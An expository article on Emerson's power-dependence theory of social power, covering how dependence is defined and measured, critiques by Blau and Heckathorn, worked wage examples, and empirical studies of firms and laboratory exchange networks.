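# Power-Dependence Theory as a Measure of Power Imbalance

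## What Emerson claimed about power and dependence

Power-dependence theory is a sociological theory of power in relationships between people, firms or states. Its central claim is that one party's power over another equals the second party's dependence on the first. An employer, for example, has power over a worker to the extent that the worker needs the job and would struggle to find a similar one. The American sociologist Richard Emerson published the theory in 1962. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Exchange Theory* (2018), his conception of power became the basis for most later work on power and exchange. Researchers in that tradition still start from it. Hasenour and Harrell, in *Exchange and Power*, describe power as emerging from patterns of dependence, not as something the power holder possesses.

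### Power belongs to a relation

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, began by criticizing his colleagues for treating power as an attribute of a person or group, as in "X is an influential person". A researcher who thinks this way asks who holds power in a town, ranks the residents and calls the ranking a power structure. His main example was Floyd Hunter's 1953 book *Community Power Structure*. Emerson objected that the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, and that such relations are often intransitive, as when X prevails over Y and Y over Z, but Z prevails over X. No ranking can represent such a circle, because someone ranked lower can always overrule the person at the top.

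Emerson argued that the statement "X has power" is empty unless one adds over whom. He concluded that wealth, skill and personality have no place in a general theory, because they may matter a great deal in one relation and not at all in another. He allowed that someone might hold power across a definite set of relations, but he wanted researchers to show this, since a general reputation for power could be little more than a halo effect.

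Emerson called the parties actors, and they can be individuals or groups. He called the tie between them a power-dependence relation. Sociologists, including Emerson, later settled on the term exchange relation, meaning a continuing tie in which each party provides something the other values. Emerson's examples of what the parties exchange ranged from oil to emotional support.

### Dependence and power

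The dependence of A on B, written D_AB, rises with the value that A places on what B provides, which Emerson called A's "motivational investment" in goals that B mediates. It falls as the same thing becomes more available to A outside the relation. A home builder who needs a loan, for example, depends more on a lender if he wants the house more, and less if there are more lenders. Value includes rewards that A receives without consciously seeking them as well as those A pursues. Availability depends partly on how hard an alternative is to use. A vacancy at another firm makes a worker less dependent on the present employer, but the reduction is smaller if the new job would require the worker to travel a long way.

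Emerson conceded that the two variables closely resemble demand and supply. He kept the word "dependence" because it applies easily to cases that economists' terms fit badly, such as children who want playmates or nations that want others to respect a treaty.

Emerson called dependence "directly proportional" to value and "inversely proportional" to availability, but he did not give a formula for combining them. He wrote that how they combine is an empirical question, and that his proposition could give only the direction of each effect. A reader of the 1962 paper can therefore infer that a miner's dependence on the mine falls when a factory opens nearby, but not by how much. Emerson also gave no standard way to measure dependence, so anyone who wants to quantify it has to add assumptions he did not make. He thought that a concept meant for so many settings could have no single proper measure,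 and that different measures need not correlate with one another, even in the same study.

Emerson defined A's power over B, P_AB, as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. The definition is not limited to one sphere of conduct. For example, if A needs B's affection, B may be able to draw A into crime, though the two are unrelated. Emerson deliberately did not require power to be legitimate, because he hoped to derive legitimacy later in the theory.

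He then joined the two concepts in a pair of equations:

P_AB = D_BA

P_BA = D_AB

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Each party's power comes from the other's need. There are two equations because dependence runs both ways in almost any lasting relationship. For example, a worker needs the employer's wages, but the employer also needs the worker's labor, and to that extent the worker has power over the employer.

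### Three children

Emerson illustrated the theory with children at play. A and B are each other's only playmates, and they enjoy the game and contribute to it equally. They depend on each other equally, so they have equal power, and Emerson expected them to adopt egalitarian rules such as taking turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B.

A now has another source of company. By the definition of dependence, D_AB falls, and B's power over A falls with it. B still has nobody but A. Some invented numbers make the steps visible. Suppose that each child's dependence on the other stood at 6 before C arrived, and that A's dependence on B then drops to 3. A's power over B is still 6, as it was before, while B's power over A is down to 3. Strictly by the equations, then, A has gained an edge without gaining any power over B. B has lost power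 over A, through a friendship in which B has no part, and neither child has become stronger, cleverer or more likeable. (C, who knows only A, is in the same weak position as B.)

Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate, even if none of the three understood what was happening. B would be without company more often and want it more, and would say "yes" to A more often than "no".

Emerson called the difference between the two powers, P_AB minus P_BA, the power advantage. By the equations, it equals D_BA minus D_AB. In the example, A has an advantage of 6 minus 3, or 3, and B's advantage is minus 3, a disadvantage. Changes in value or availability can reduce A's advantage, and most of Emerson's paper concerns these changes, which he called balancing operations.

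Emerson called the average of the two dependences the cohesion of the relation, though later writers often call it mutual dependence. In the example it falls from 6 to 4.5 when C arrives, so the relation becomes looser as well as less equal. Cohesion and imbalance need not change together. Lawler (1992), in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, imagined a scale on which each party's power can run from 1 to 10. If the powers in a relation change from 2 and 8 to 4 and 6, the advantage shrinks from 6 to 2 while the total stays at 10. Both powers may also rise at once, as when a union builds up its strike fund while management builds up stocks to last through a lockout. Lawler concluded that power in Emerson's theory is not a fixed sum for two parties to divide.

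### Why balanced power is still power

Emerson argued that when A and B have equal power over each other, the two powers do not cancel. He asked readers to compare two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the Chicago students who together murdered a boy in 1924. Both pairs may be balanced, but Leopold and Loeb each had a profound hold over the other. Such a relation need not show any pattern of dominance, yet each party may still do things at the other's wish that he would never have done alone.

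The sociologist Peter Blau took the opposite view two years later. Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, treated power as inherently one-sided, the ability to impose one's will that remains after subtracting the other side's restraints, and wrote that "mutual influence of equal strength indicate lack of power". The disagreement is partly about words, since what Blau called power is close to what Emerson called a power advantage, but the choice of words still matters. Baldwin (1978), in *Power and Social Exchange*, pointed to nuclear deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side was restraining the other with some success, so it would be odd to say that neither had power. A definition based only on the difference in power cannot distinguish two deeply interdependent parties from two that have nothing to do with each other, because the difference is zero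 in both cases.

Laboratory evidence suggests that the distinction between power imbalance and mutual dependence matters for behaviour. In experiments that Lawler summarised, pairs of subjects bargained over a single issue through a series of offers, and the experimenters varied how good a deal each could expect from an alternative opponent. In the examples he gave, 63% and 75% of pairs reached agreement when both had poor alternatives, and so depended heavily on each other, compared with 13% and 19% when both had good alternatives. Power was equal in all these pairs, so a measure of imbalance alone would have missed the difference in mutual dependence.

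Baldwin raised another objection to Blau that applies equally to Emerson's subtraction. If A can get B to play the piano and B can get A to rake the yard, it is hard to say which of them has more power, because social life has no equivalent of money in which to express both. Emerson's definition offers a unit of sorts, the amount of resistance overcome, but he gave no scale for comparing B's resistance to playing the piano with A's resistance to raking the yard. The problem is slight among the children, who all want the same thing from one another, but considerable between a state and its citizens. In cases like the latter, one can sometimes defend a judgement about which side has the advantage, but not a figure for its size.

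### Power that nobody uses

Emerson treats power as a capacity that becomes visible only if A makes a demand that goes against B's wishes. After C arrives, A could insist on choosing every game. On Emerson's account, A has this power even if A is too kind to use it or hasn't noticed it.

French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, had already defined a person's power as the maximum influence he could exert, and had noted that he may often choose to exert less. They likened power to potential energy and influence to kinetic energy. Later exchange theorists speak of power use when a stronger party actually obtains unequal terms. Lawler distinguished the capability, the tactics by which a party tries to exploit it, and the influence that results. For example, a union whose members would be hard to replace has a capability, but it must still decide whether to threaten a strike, and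 the threat may not work. Lawler's distinction seems justified, because a researcher who defines power as influence achieved can't ask when stronger parties choose not to use their power, or how a weaker party sometimes gets the better outcome.

If A has the advantage and B does not give way, a defender of the theory can always say that A chose not to use its power. Emerson limited this excuse by holding that imbalance encourages the use of power, so an advantage should have visible effects over time even if it has none on a given occasion. He left the conditions under which people use their power for later research.

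### What kind of claim the equation is

Emerson called P_AB = D_BA a premise, and he had no separate measurements of power and dependence to show that they were equal. The equation links a concept about conduct (how much resistance A can overcome) to one about circumstances (how much B wants something and where else B can get it). Someone who measures B's dependence and reports the result as A's power is therefore assuming the equation rather than testing it.

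The premise has to be tested through its consequences, by measuring or manipulating dependence, separately observing how far B's conduct changes in response to demands, and checking whether it changes as the theory implies. Emerson reported two experiments of this general kind, in which the powerful party was a group and a member's conformity was the sign of its power. Conformity rose with the member's investment in the group and fell with the member's acceptance in alternative groups, which matches the two determinants of dependence. Emerson gave each finding one line, without figures. The findings bear only on the direction of the relationship, and would fit equally well if power rose with the square of dependence. Most of the evidence one could gather for the premise has this limit, though the direction is enough for many purposes.

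### Where the idea came from

The idea that the needier party is weaker predates Emerson. In 1938 the sociologist Willard Waller, whom Emerson did not cite, formulated the principle of least interest in his writing on the family: whoever cares less about continuing a relationship has more power in it. In Emerson's terms, this principle identifies which party has the power advantage, but not how dependent each party is or how alternatives affect that dependence.

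Emerson cited the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, acknowledging that their 1959 book *The Social Psychology of Groups* had given the link between power and dependence a similar emphasis. *Social exchange and power* (Molm, 2010) also draws on both accounts. Thibaut and Kelley supposed that people compare what they get from a relationship with what they could get outside it. UConn's teaching page *Interdependence* gives the example of Mary, who is new in town and likes company. She may go bowling with Abe, and even pay for him, without liking him much, because he has other friends and she does not. In that account, Mary acts on what she believes her alternatives are, even if she is wrong, whereas the children in Emerson's example can be more or less dependent before any of them notices. When Emerson restated his theory in 1972, he replaced "availability" with Thibaut and Kelley's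 phrase "comparison level for alternatives", in a passage quoted on TheorizeIt's *Social exchange theory* page.

George Homans introduced the idea of social behaviour as exchange into sociology but offered less on power itself. Emerson connected the strain of an unbalanced relation with Homans's work on fairness in the distribution of rewards. But according to Baldwin, Homans later admitted that the word "power" does not appear in the 1961 edition of his main book. Homans first made the principle of least interest the essential characteristic of power in the 1974 revision.

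Blau later reworked Emerson's scheme. He found the underlying idea suggestive but thought the emphasis on balancing was unfortunate, because it drew attention away from how imbalances arise. He therefore asked what people can do when they need a service that someone else controls. They can offer something the other person wants in return, get the service elsewhere, take it by force, or learn to do without it. If they can do none of these, they have to comply.

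## Estimating dependence between two parties

Emerson identified the factors that raise or lower dependence but did not specify how to calculate it. The usual way to measure it in a particular relationship is to estimate how much each party would lose if the relationship ended.

The analyst first names the two parties, and this choice affects the answer. A supermarket can replace one cashier within a week, but it could not open if all its cashiers left. The analyst then lists what each party gets from the other, including benefits that no contract mentions, such as friendly colleagues, and values each item from the recipient's standpoint. Next, the analyst finds each party's best alternative, which may be another partner or simply doing without, and subtracts the burden of switching to it (the search, the retraining, the weeks without income). The result is the party's outside option, the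 best it can get without a deal with its present partner. A party's dependence is the gap between what it has now and its outside option. Finally, the analyst compares the two parties' gaps.

Emerson never set out this procedure, but it fits his view that the more someone must give up to use an alternative, the less it reduces their dependence. He compared this idea to the economic concept of opportunity cost, the value of the best option given up.

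### Two formulas

Emerson's phrases "directly proportional" and "inversely proportional" suggest a quotient. If V is the value of what a party gets and a is its availability elsewhere, then

D = V / a

The procedure above subtracts instead. If O is the outside option, then

D = V − O

To compare the two, let a be the probability that the party could get the same thing elsewhere, and let c be the cost of switching. Switching is then worth aV − c on average and going without is worth nothing, so O is whichever of the two is larger. If switching costs nothing, the second formula becomes D = V(1 − a). For something worth 100, the formulas give these results:

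| Chance of getting it elsewhere | Value divided by availability | Loss on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 100 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Both columns fall as availability rises, as Emerson required, but the quotient gives implausible results at the extremes. If a child can get a certain sticker from only one classmate, the quotient makes her infinitely dependent on that classmate, however little she cares about stickers. If a worker could move to an identical job next door, he would lose nothing by leaving, but the quotient still sets his dependence at the full value of his present job.

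The formulas can also disagree about which of two people is more dependent. Suppose the first person gets something worth 100 and has an 80% chance of finding it elsewhere, while the second gets something worth 40 and has a 40% chance. The first person looks more dependent by the quotients, which are 125 and 100, but the second looks more dependent by the losses, which are 20 and 24. Emerson's two experiments can't determine which formula is right because they showed only the direction of each effect.

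The better argument for using the loss is that it explains why B's dependence should equal the resistance that A can overcome. Suppose B would lose 50 by leaving and believes that A will end the relation if B refuses a demand. B then has reason to accept any demand that leaves B worse off by less than 50 and to refuse any that leaves B worse off by more. The most resistance that A can overcome is therefore 50, which is also B's dependence. However, B may doubt that A would end the relation, because A usually loses something too when it ends.

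### An employer and a worker

Suppose a furniture maker pays a machine operator $3,000 a month. She values her flexible hours and short commute at another $300, so the job is worth $3,300 a month to her. Her best alternative job is worth $2,700 a month, and moving to it would cost her $4,800 in lost pay and retraining, or $200 a month if she expects to stay in the new job for two years.

The firm earns $4,500 a month from her work and keeps $1,500 after paying her. A replacement on the same wage would be slightly less productive and leave the firm $1,400 a month. Finding and training that person would cost $2,400, or $100 a month over two years.

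| Dollars per month | Operator | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the present relation | 3,300 | 1,500 |
| Best alternative | 2,700 | 1,400 |
| Cost of switching | 200 | 100 |
| Outside option | 2,500 | 1,300 |
| Loss on leaving | 800 | 200 |

By Emerson's equations, the firm's power over the operator is 800 and hers over the firm is 200. These figures depend on assumptions, such as how long she expects to stay in the new job. If she expected to stay one year instead of two, the monthly cost of switching would double to $400 and her dependence would rise to $1,000. An analyst should therefore try several plausible lengths of stay before trusting the result.

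### Difference, ratio and sum

The difference between the two losses, 600, is the firm's power advantage. Their ratio shows that the operator is four times as dependent as the firm. Their sum, 1,000, measures mutual dependence, as does their average, 500. The difference, ratio and sum measure different things, as adding two more jobs to the comparison shows.

| Job | Worker's loss | Employer's loss | Difference | Ratio | Sum |
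|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operator | 800 | 200 | 600 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Engineer at a remote plant | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 | 1.25 | 5,400 |
| Casual shift worker | 40 | 10 | 30 | 4 | 50 |

The operator and the engineer face the same power advantage, but the engineer's employer would lose $2,400 a month by dismissing her, while the operator's employer would lose only $200. The engineer therefore has good reason to doubt a threat of dismissal. Neither she nor her employer could easily end the relationship, so both have a reason to settle a dispute.

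The ratio separates these two cases but treats the operator and the casual worker alike, though the casual worker could leave and lose very little. It is also undefined when one party's loss is zero. An analyst who reports only one measure of imbalance should name it and give the sum alongside it.

Adding two parties' dependences gives the same total for 1 and 9 as for 5 and 5, although the second relation is more mutual in any ordinary sense. Multiplying them separates those two cases but gives the same product for 1 and 9 as for 3 and 3. Gulati and Sytch (2007) considered both methods in *Dependence Asymmetry and Joint Dependence in Interorganizational Relationships*, a study of car makers and their suppliers. They chose the sum, in line with Emerson, and got similar results when they repeated the analysis with the product.

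### Comparing one party's loss with the other's

Measuring both parties' losses in dollars hides the hardest problem in the procedure. If the operator loses $800 a month, she may fall behind on her rent, while the owner of the firm may barely notice a loss of $200. To account for what the losses mean to the parties, an analyst has to measure them in utility, or how much a person values an outcome. But utility has no natural unit, and multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten would not change any of her choices. If the analyst divides the operator's figures by ten and leaves the firm's alone, her loss becomes 80 against 200, and the firm now appears more dependent. Using the ratio of the losses does not solve the problem, because it also changes, from 4 to 0.4.

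In 1983, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn argued in *Social Forces* that power-dependence theory relies on comparing different people's utilities but has no valid method for doing so. He proposed extending the theory with a concept of resistance, which compares quantities only within one person. A party's resistance to an offer is usually defined as how far the offer falls short of the party's best hope, divided by how far having no agreement would fall short of it. Both amounts are in the same person's units, so the units cancel.

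In the furniture maker's case, the operator would leave if her wage fell below $2,200, and the firm would replace her if it rose above $3,200, so they are in effect bargaining over a range of $1,000. At $3,000 she is $200 short of her best hope, and without agreement she would be $1,000 short, so her resistance is 0.2. The firm is $800 short of its own best hope, so its resistance is 0.8. Their resistance is equal at $2,700. Multiplying the operator's utilities by ten would not change any of these figures.

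Emerson, Karen Cook, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi replied in the same journal. Their title, "Valid Predictions from Invalid Comparisons", indicates their defence, that a theory may predict behaviour correctly even if it makes a comparison that nobody can strictly justify. This is reasonable for laboratory work, where experimenters can pay every subject at the same rate per point and assign positions at random, so that people who care a great deal about money are as likely to end up in a strong position as in a weak one. In the furniture example, equal dependence in dollars and equal resistance also give the same wage, $2,700, at which the operator and the firm would each lose $500 by parting.

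Heckathorn's objection is harder to answer outside the laboratory, because nobody assigns people at random to be workers or employers. Analysts can express each loss as a share of the party's total resources. The operator would lose about 24% of what she gets from the job, and a firm that makes $20,000 a month would lose 1% of its profit. But this assumes that equal shares matter equally to both, which is still a comparison between persons, although an explicit one. It may be more useful to ask how wrong the common scale would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Since the operator's loss is four times the firm's, she is the more dependent party unless a dollar matters more than four times as much to the firm as to her. Few people would believe that, so the direction of the imbalance is fairly secure. It would not be secure if the ratio were 1.25, as it is for the engineer.

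### Alternatives on paper

Analysts who lack the information to estimate outside options often count alternatives instead, but a count can understate or overstate dependence. In a town with ten furniture makers, the operator has nine alternatives to her current employer. If seven of them aren't hiring, another requires a licence she doesn't have, and the last can't start her for three months when she has savings for one, then none of the nine reduces her dependence. Yet a single firm that would hire her tomorrow on the same terms would reduce her dependence to what she would lose by moving, and eight more like it would serve mainly as backups.

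The estimate therefore depends on whether someone would actually supply enough of the good, in time and at a bearable price. In the earlier formula, a is the probability of this, and a long list of possible suppliers does not necessarily raise it.

Gulati and Sytch asked buyers at car makers thirteen questions about dependence. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers vary together, to separate the manufacturer's dependence from the supplier's. The number of alternative buyers that a supplier had was only weakly related to either, and they dropped it. Two questions about the manufacturer's alternatives were more strongly related: whether there were enough potential suppliers to ensure adequate competition, and whether satisfactory short-term sources were available. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the count concerned the suppliers' alternatives, which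 a buyer at Ford may not have known well. Still, it is some reason to ask about adequate supply when possible.

### Reading dependence off the outcome

Researchers need to estimate dependence from facts they can establish before anyone makes a demand, such as vacancies, savings and the time it takes to train a replacement. If they infer dependence from the outcome, their explanation is circular. Suppose a firm cuts a worker's pay and she stays. An analyst might conclude that she was dependent on the job, and then use her dependence to explain why she stayed. If she had left, the same analyst would have concluded that she was not dependent, so no outcome could have counted against the theory.

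A subtler form of the problem can affect even a careful calculation of losses, because the size of each loss depends on the current terms. Suppose the furniture maker uses all its power to push the operator's wage down to $2,200. The job is now worth $2,500 to her, the same as her outside option, so she would lose nothing by leaving. The firm would lose $1,000 a month if she left, because it makes a large profit from her work. An analyst who calculated the losses at this point would conclude that the firm had no power over her, even though it had just used its power to cut her wage as far as it could.

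The arithmetic is correct, but it measures power that the stronger party has not yet used. At $3,000, the firm could still push for a lower wage. The two losses would have been equal at $2,700, the division that exchange theorists call equi-dependent. To measure the underlying capacity, one should calculate both losses at the same reference wage, such as the going rate in the trade, and treat the actual wage as a result to be explained. The sum of the losses avoids this problem because it is $1,000 at every wage in the example, since one side gains what the other gives up.

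*Interpersonal Power* (2015), a review in the *Journal of Management*, lists measurement among the "tough issues" that writers on power usually avoid. It also lists endogeneity, a statistical problem that arises when, for example, a supposed effect also influences its cause.

### Dependence between firms

Much of the work on measuring dependence outside the laboratory concerns companies and draws on resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). According to the theory, organizations need resources that others control, and their managers try to secure those resources while giving up as little autonomy as possible. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb (2009) trace the theory's account of power to Emerson and illustrate it with General Motors, which could not easily buy car bodies in volume from anyone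 but Fisher Body, while Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors. Managers in such a position can look for other suppliers, form an alliance, offer the partner a seat on the board or merge with it, with each step constraining the firm more than the one before.

Researchers have used government statistics to estimate dependence. Figures on industry concentration indicate how few alternative partners a firm has, and input-output tables show how much one industry buys from another. But Davis and Cobb warn that a pattern among industries need not hold among the firms within them. Pfeffer and Salancik had reported that the sharing of directors between competitors varied with industry concentration. American law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914, and Davis and Cobb found no true cases among individual firms. The apparent cases probably arose because the industry categories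 were broad enough to include firms that didn't compete. A single code for chemicals covered the drug maker Merck, the cosmetics company Avon and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams.

By 2003 Pfeffer himself complained that the theory had become little more than a "metaphorical statement about organizations". In response, *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) examined every study in 29 journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011 to see how researchers had used it.

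Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, attributed the trouble partly to ambiguities in the theory. Pfeffer and Salancik had combined imbalance and mutual dependence into a single notion of interdependence, and Casciaro and Piskorski separated them again. According to Wu and colleagues, they measured mutual dependence as the sum or average of the two dependences, and imbalance as the stronger party's power divided by the weaker's. Casciaro and Piskorski then studied mergers and acquisitions between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000, and found that mutual dependence promoted mergers while power imbalance hindered them.

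They explain the second result by arguing that a merger needs two willing parties. The weaker firm would like to absorb the firm it depends on, but the stronger one already gets good terms and would give up its advantage by merging. A study with a single measure of interdependence could easily miss both effects, because they work in opposite directions.

In a later paper, *When More Power Makes Actors Worse Off*, Piskorski and Casciaro (2006) argued that an advantage in power can reduce the stronger party's total gains. The stronger party takes a larger share of the gains from each exchange, they argued, but the parties then exchange less often, partly because the weaker side finds the terms unfair. For example, a party that takes 70% of a total gain of 60 gets 42, less than the 50 it would get from an equal split of 100. They predicted that this loss would occur when mutual dependence was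 high, and profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported the prediction.

### Ford, Chrysler and their suppliers

Gulati and Sytch studied individual relationships between buyers and suppliers, which avoids the problem with industry averages. After 37 interviews at Ford and Chrysler, they surveyed the buyers responsible for particular components and asked each about two of the largest suppliers. The 131 buyers who replied described 262 relationships. Removing cases with missing data and components made in-house left 151 relationships with 113 suppliers.

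Several of Gulati and Sytch's questions come close to measuring what each side would lose if the relationship ended. Buyers rated how much trouble and expense switching suppliers would take, and whether the supplier would face a serious financial crisis if the manufacturer withdrew its business. Other questions covered the volume of trade and each side's share of the other's business. Because only one side answered, Gulati and Sytch had the companies check three of the measures against internal records for a fifth of the surveys, and the two sources agreed closely. They built one scale for each party's dependence, added the scales to get mutual dependence, and subtracted one from the other to find which party had the advantage. The supplier had it in 72 relationships and the manufacturer in 79.

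Manufacturers did worse where they had the advantage, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Supplier performance for the manufacturer was measured on a seven-point scale covering areas such as price, quality and flexibility. Each additional point of manufacturer's advantage was associated with a score about 0.3 points lower, and each additional point of mutual dependence with a score almost 0.6 points higher. An advantage for the supplier had no clear effect.

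Gulati and Sytch suggested that manufacturers who squeeze a dependent supplier damage the cooperation that benefits both. In a summary of the study for managers, Sytch and Gulati (2008) described the dominant partner as "claiming a bigger share of a rapidly shrinking pie". One manager told them that "bullying the supplier does not pay in the long run". Consistent with this account, the penalty for the manufacturer's advantage shrank and lost statistical significance once they controlled for the quality of the information the two firms exchanged.

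The result for mutual dependence needs more caution. Gulati and Sytch used a statistical method that allows for influence in both directions, and found signs that good performance also increased mutual dependence. In addition, most of the performance questions asked buyers to rate a supplier against the best alternative supplier. A buyer who rates a supplier far above the best alternative is also reporting that the manufacturer depends on that supplier, because it would lose a lot by leaving. Some of the association may therefore exist because the performance and dependence questions measured nearly the same thing.

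Gulati and Sytch found no effect of supplier advantage, which they explained by saying that suppliers had power but did not use it. Many were small firms that feared the manufacturers and could not spare the money or attention for a fight. A purchasing agent said that most "don't even dare to try this with us". They also cited a 1981 study by Molm, in which unequal power explained at most 28% of the variation in how much people used their power.

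Heckathorn's problem suggests another explanation, which is that some of the 72 suppliers may never have had an advantage to use. Gulati and Sytch standardized their questions, so a score of zero meant average for the sample. A supplier therefore had an "advantage" in their data if its dependence was lower, relative to the average for suppliers, than its customer's dependence was, relative to the average across manufacturer relationships. That supplier might still have had far more to lose than Ford or Chrysler did. Standardizing also makes a fairly even split between supplier and manufacturer advantages likely, whatever the real balance of power in the industry.

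## Adding the network of alternatives

The calculation of the machine operator's dependence on the furniture maker treated the value of her best alternative, a job worth $2,700 a month to her, as fixed. Suppose that job is at a sawmill. The sawmill's offer depends partly on whom else it could hire. If two other experienced operators apply, it can offer less, and she depends more on the furniture maker, although nothing has changed between the two of them. If a boatyard hires both applicants, the sawmill has to raise its offer and her dependence falls again.

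Her outside option therefore depends partly on bargaining among people she may never meet. An analyst will miss this by looking only at her and the furniture maker, or by listing her alternative partners without asking what alternatives they have. In Emerson's example of the three children, a new friendship weakened a child who had no part in it, but such effects can also reach people more than one step away. In 1972, Emerson extended his theory to exchange networks. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel define these in *Social Exchange Networks* as sets of at least three parties, each with a tie to at least one other.

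### Negative and positive connections

Two exchange relations that share a party can be negatively or positively connected. The connection is negative if using one relation means forgoing the other. For example, a household that needs one new boiler and hires one heating engineer has no work for a second. The connection is positive if exchange in one relation depends on exchange in the other. A fruit wholesaler, for example, can sell pears to a grocer only after buying them from a grower.

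The kind of connection determines how a change in one relation affects dependence in the other. The household depends less on the first engineer when a second sets up in town, while the wholesaler depends more on the grower when the grocer doubles her order for pears. One can identify the kind of connection by imagining that one of the two relations ended and asking how much the shared party would then need the remaining partner. The connection is negative if the shared party would need that partner more than before, and positive if it would need them less, as when the grocer closes and the wholesaler no longer has any use for pears. If the need would not change, the two relations are not connected.

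Studies define positive connection differently. Neuhofer and colleagues call relations positively connected when they are independent, so that a party can trade with several partners in the same round. Under the definition Emerson, Karen Cook and their co-workers used in the 1980s, such relations would not be connected at all. Comparing studies therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

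To draw a network, the analyst draws a dot for each party and a line between any two who could realistically trade, and writes the value of a deal between them beside the line. For each pair of lines that meet at a dot, the analyst applies the test and writes a minus or a plus between them. The sign belongs to the pair of lines because one party can have connections of both kinds. If the wholesaler can buy pears from either of two growers and needs only one load, the two growers' lines have a minus between them, and each grower's line has a plus between it and the grocer's line.

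Whether relations are connected also depends on capacity. A factory with ten vacancies and six applicants can hire one without turning another away, so its relations with them are not yet connected. They become negatively connected when the applicants outnumber the vacancies. A drawing is therefore correct only for one state of the market, and the analyst should redo the signs when demand changes. A reasonable rule for where to end the drawing is to keep adding the partners of partners until another layer no longer changes anyone's likely outside option by much.

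Most laboratory experiments have used negatively connected networks, as Neuhofer and colleagues note, and few models make predictions for positively connected ones. The evidence on rival suppliers is therefore much better than the evidence on brokers.

### Four people with equal numbers of partners

Cook and Emerson (1978), in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks*, reported an early laboratory test of the theory on groups larger than a pair. Four people bargained in each network, and each could deal with any of the other three. The experimenters varied power by changing how much the deals were worth. In the balanced network, every relation was equally valuable. In the unbalanced one, a deal with one person, whom the experimenters regarded as central, was worth more than a deal between any two of the others.

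Suppose, for example, that a deal with the central person gives the two parties 24 points to divide, while a deal between two of the others gives them 8, or 4 each if they split evenly. Any of the others should therefore accept as little as 4 from the central person, who can keep up to 20. The central person doesn't need to offer more, because she can make another 24-point deal with someone in the same position.

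As predicted, the gap between what the central person and the others earned shrank to a very low level as bargaining went on in the balanced networks, but it persisted in the unbalanced ones. Cook and Emerson also found that people exercised the power of their position without knowing which position they had or how much power it gave them. To do so, a person in a strong position only has to take the better of two offers. The finding supports Emerson's earlier claim that a child with a second playmate would come to dominate even if none of the children understood why.

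Concern for equity also held the stronger party back. When Cook and Emerson told participants about large inequalities in earnings, those in strong positions began to ask for less and those in weak positions for more. The values of the relations had not changed, so the shift was in the use of power, not in the underlying power. Someone who estimates power from the terms of exchange alone could mistake the effect of this information for a change in dependence.

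The second was commitment, Cook and Emerson's term for a tendency to deal repeatedly with the same partner when others were available. The more committed people were, the less the stronger ones used their power. This makes sense because a strong party who always returns to the same partner no longer uses the alternatives that made her strong. Women formed stronger commitments than men where power was unequal, but a single experiment from the 1970s is weak evidence for any general claim about the sexes.

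Later experiments suggest that people pass up better deals partly because they fear being cheated. *The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty* (Cheshire and Cook, 2004) describes a study by Peter Kollock in which some traders learned the true value of the goods only after they had finished negotiating. These traders were more likely than others to stay with partners who had proved honest, even when a stranger might have offered a more profitable exchange. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe let people keep their present partner or enter a pool of unknown ones. The pool always had the higher expected value, yet people gave up sizeable gains to avoid the risk of a dishonest partner.

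An untested partner may be a worse alternative than the expected payment suggests. A manufacturer that could save 5% by switching to an unknown supplier, but fears that the parts will fail, depends on its present supplier more than the 5% saving implies. What looks like loyalty may partly be a correct valuation of a risky alternative. The structure of the network also limits commitment. In an experiment by Eric Rice, the risk that partners would renege encouraged people to stay together when everyone could find a partner, but not when the network left two of the four people without a deal in every round. People who have just been left out have a strong reason to try to break up someone else's partnership.

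### A network that separates centrality from power

In the unbalanced four-person network, the central person also had the power. Many network researchers would have predicted this without Emerson's theory, because they assumed that central positions are powerful. Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi designed a network in which that assumption and Emerson's theory lead to different predictions, and reported the results in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983).

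Five people stand in a line, F–E–D–E–F. The letters name positions, and D does not stand for dependence here. Each pair of neighbours in the line can divide 24 points. The two F's can also deal with each other, but for only 8 points. Each person can complete at most one deal per bargaining period, so all the connections are negative.

Position D is in the middle by any ordinary standard. Researchers commonly measure centrality by counting a position's direct links (degree), by adding up how many steps it is from everyone else (closeness), or by counting the pairs of other people whose shortest route runs through it (betweenness). Using only the 24-point links, the three measures come out as follows:

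| Position | Direct links | Total steps to the other four | Pairs whose route runs through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Fewer steps mean a more central position, so D ranks first on closeness. It also ranks first on betweenness and ties with E on direct links. If centrality produced power, D should get the best terms. Cook and her colleagues used power-dependence theory to predict that the E's would instead, because each E has a neighbour, F, with no good alternative. An F who fails to reach a deal with E can hope for only about 4 points from the other F. By the same reasoning as before, E can in theory obtain at most 20 points.

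The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to one of the five positions for a series of bargaining periods. Participants made offers and counter-offers, and a pair who failed to agree got nothing from each other. Participants did not know that there were 24 points to divide, so they could not work out how much a partner was earning. Cook and her colleagues restricted this information because the earlier experiment had shown that concern for equity could reduce the use of power, and they wanted to see the effect of position alone.

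Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, reports that the E's earned an average of 13.97 points per deal with D and 15.43 per deal with an F. Each deal split 24 points, so D averaged 10.03 points per deal with an E, and an F averaged 8.57. D was the most central person in the network but earned less than the E's in their deals, so the centrality prediction failed.

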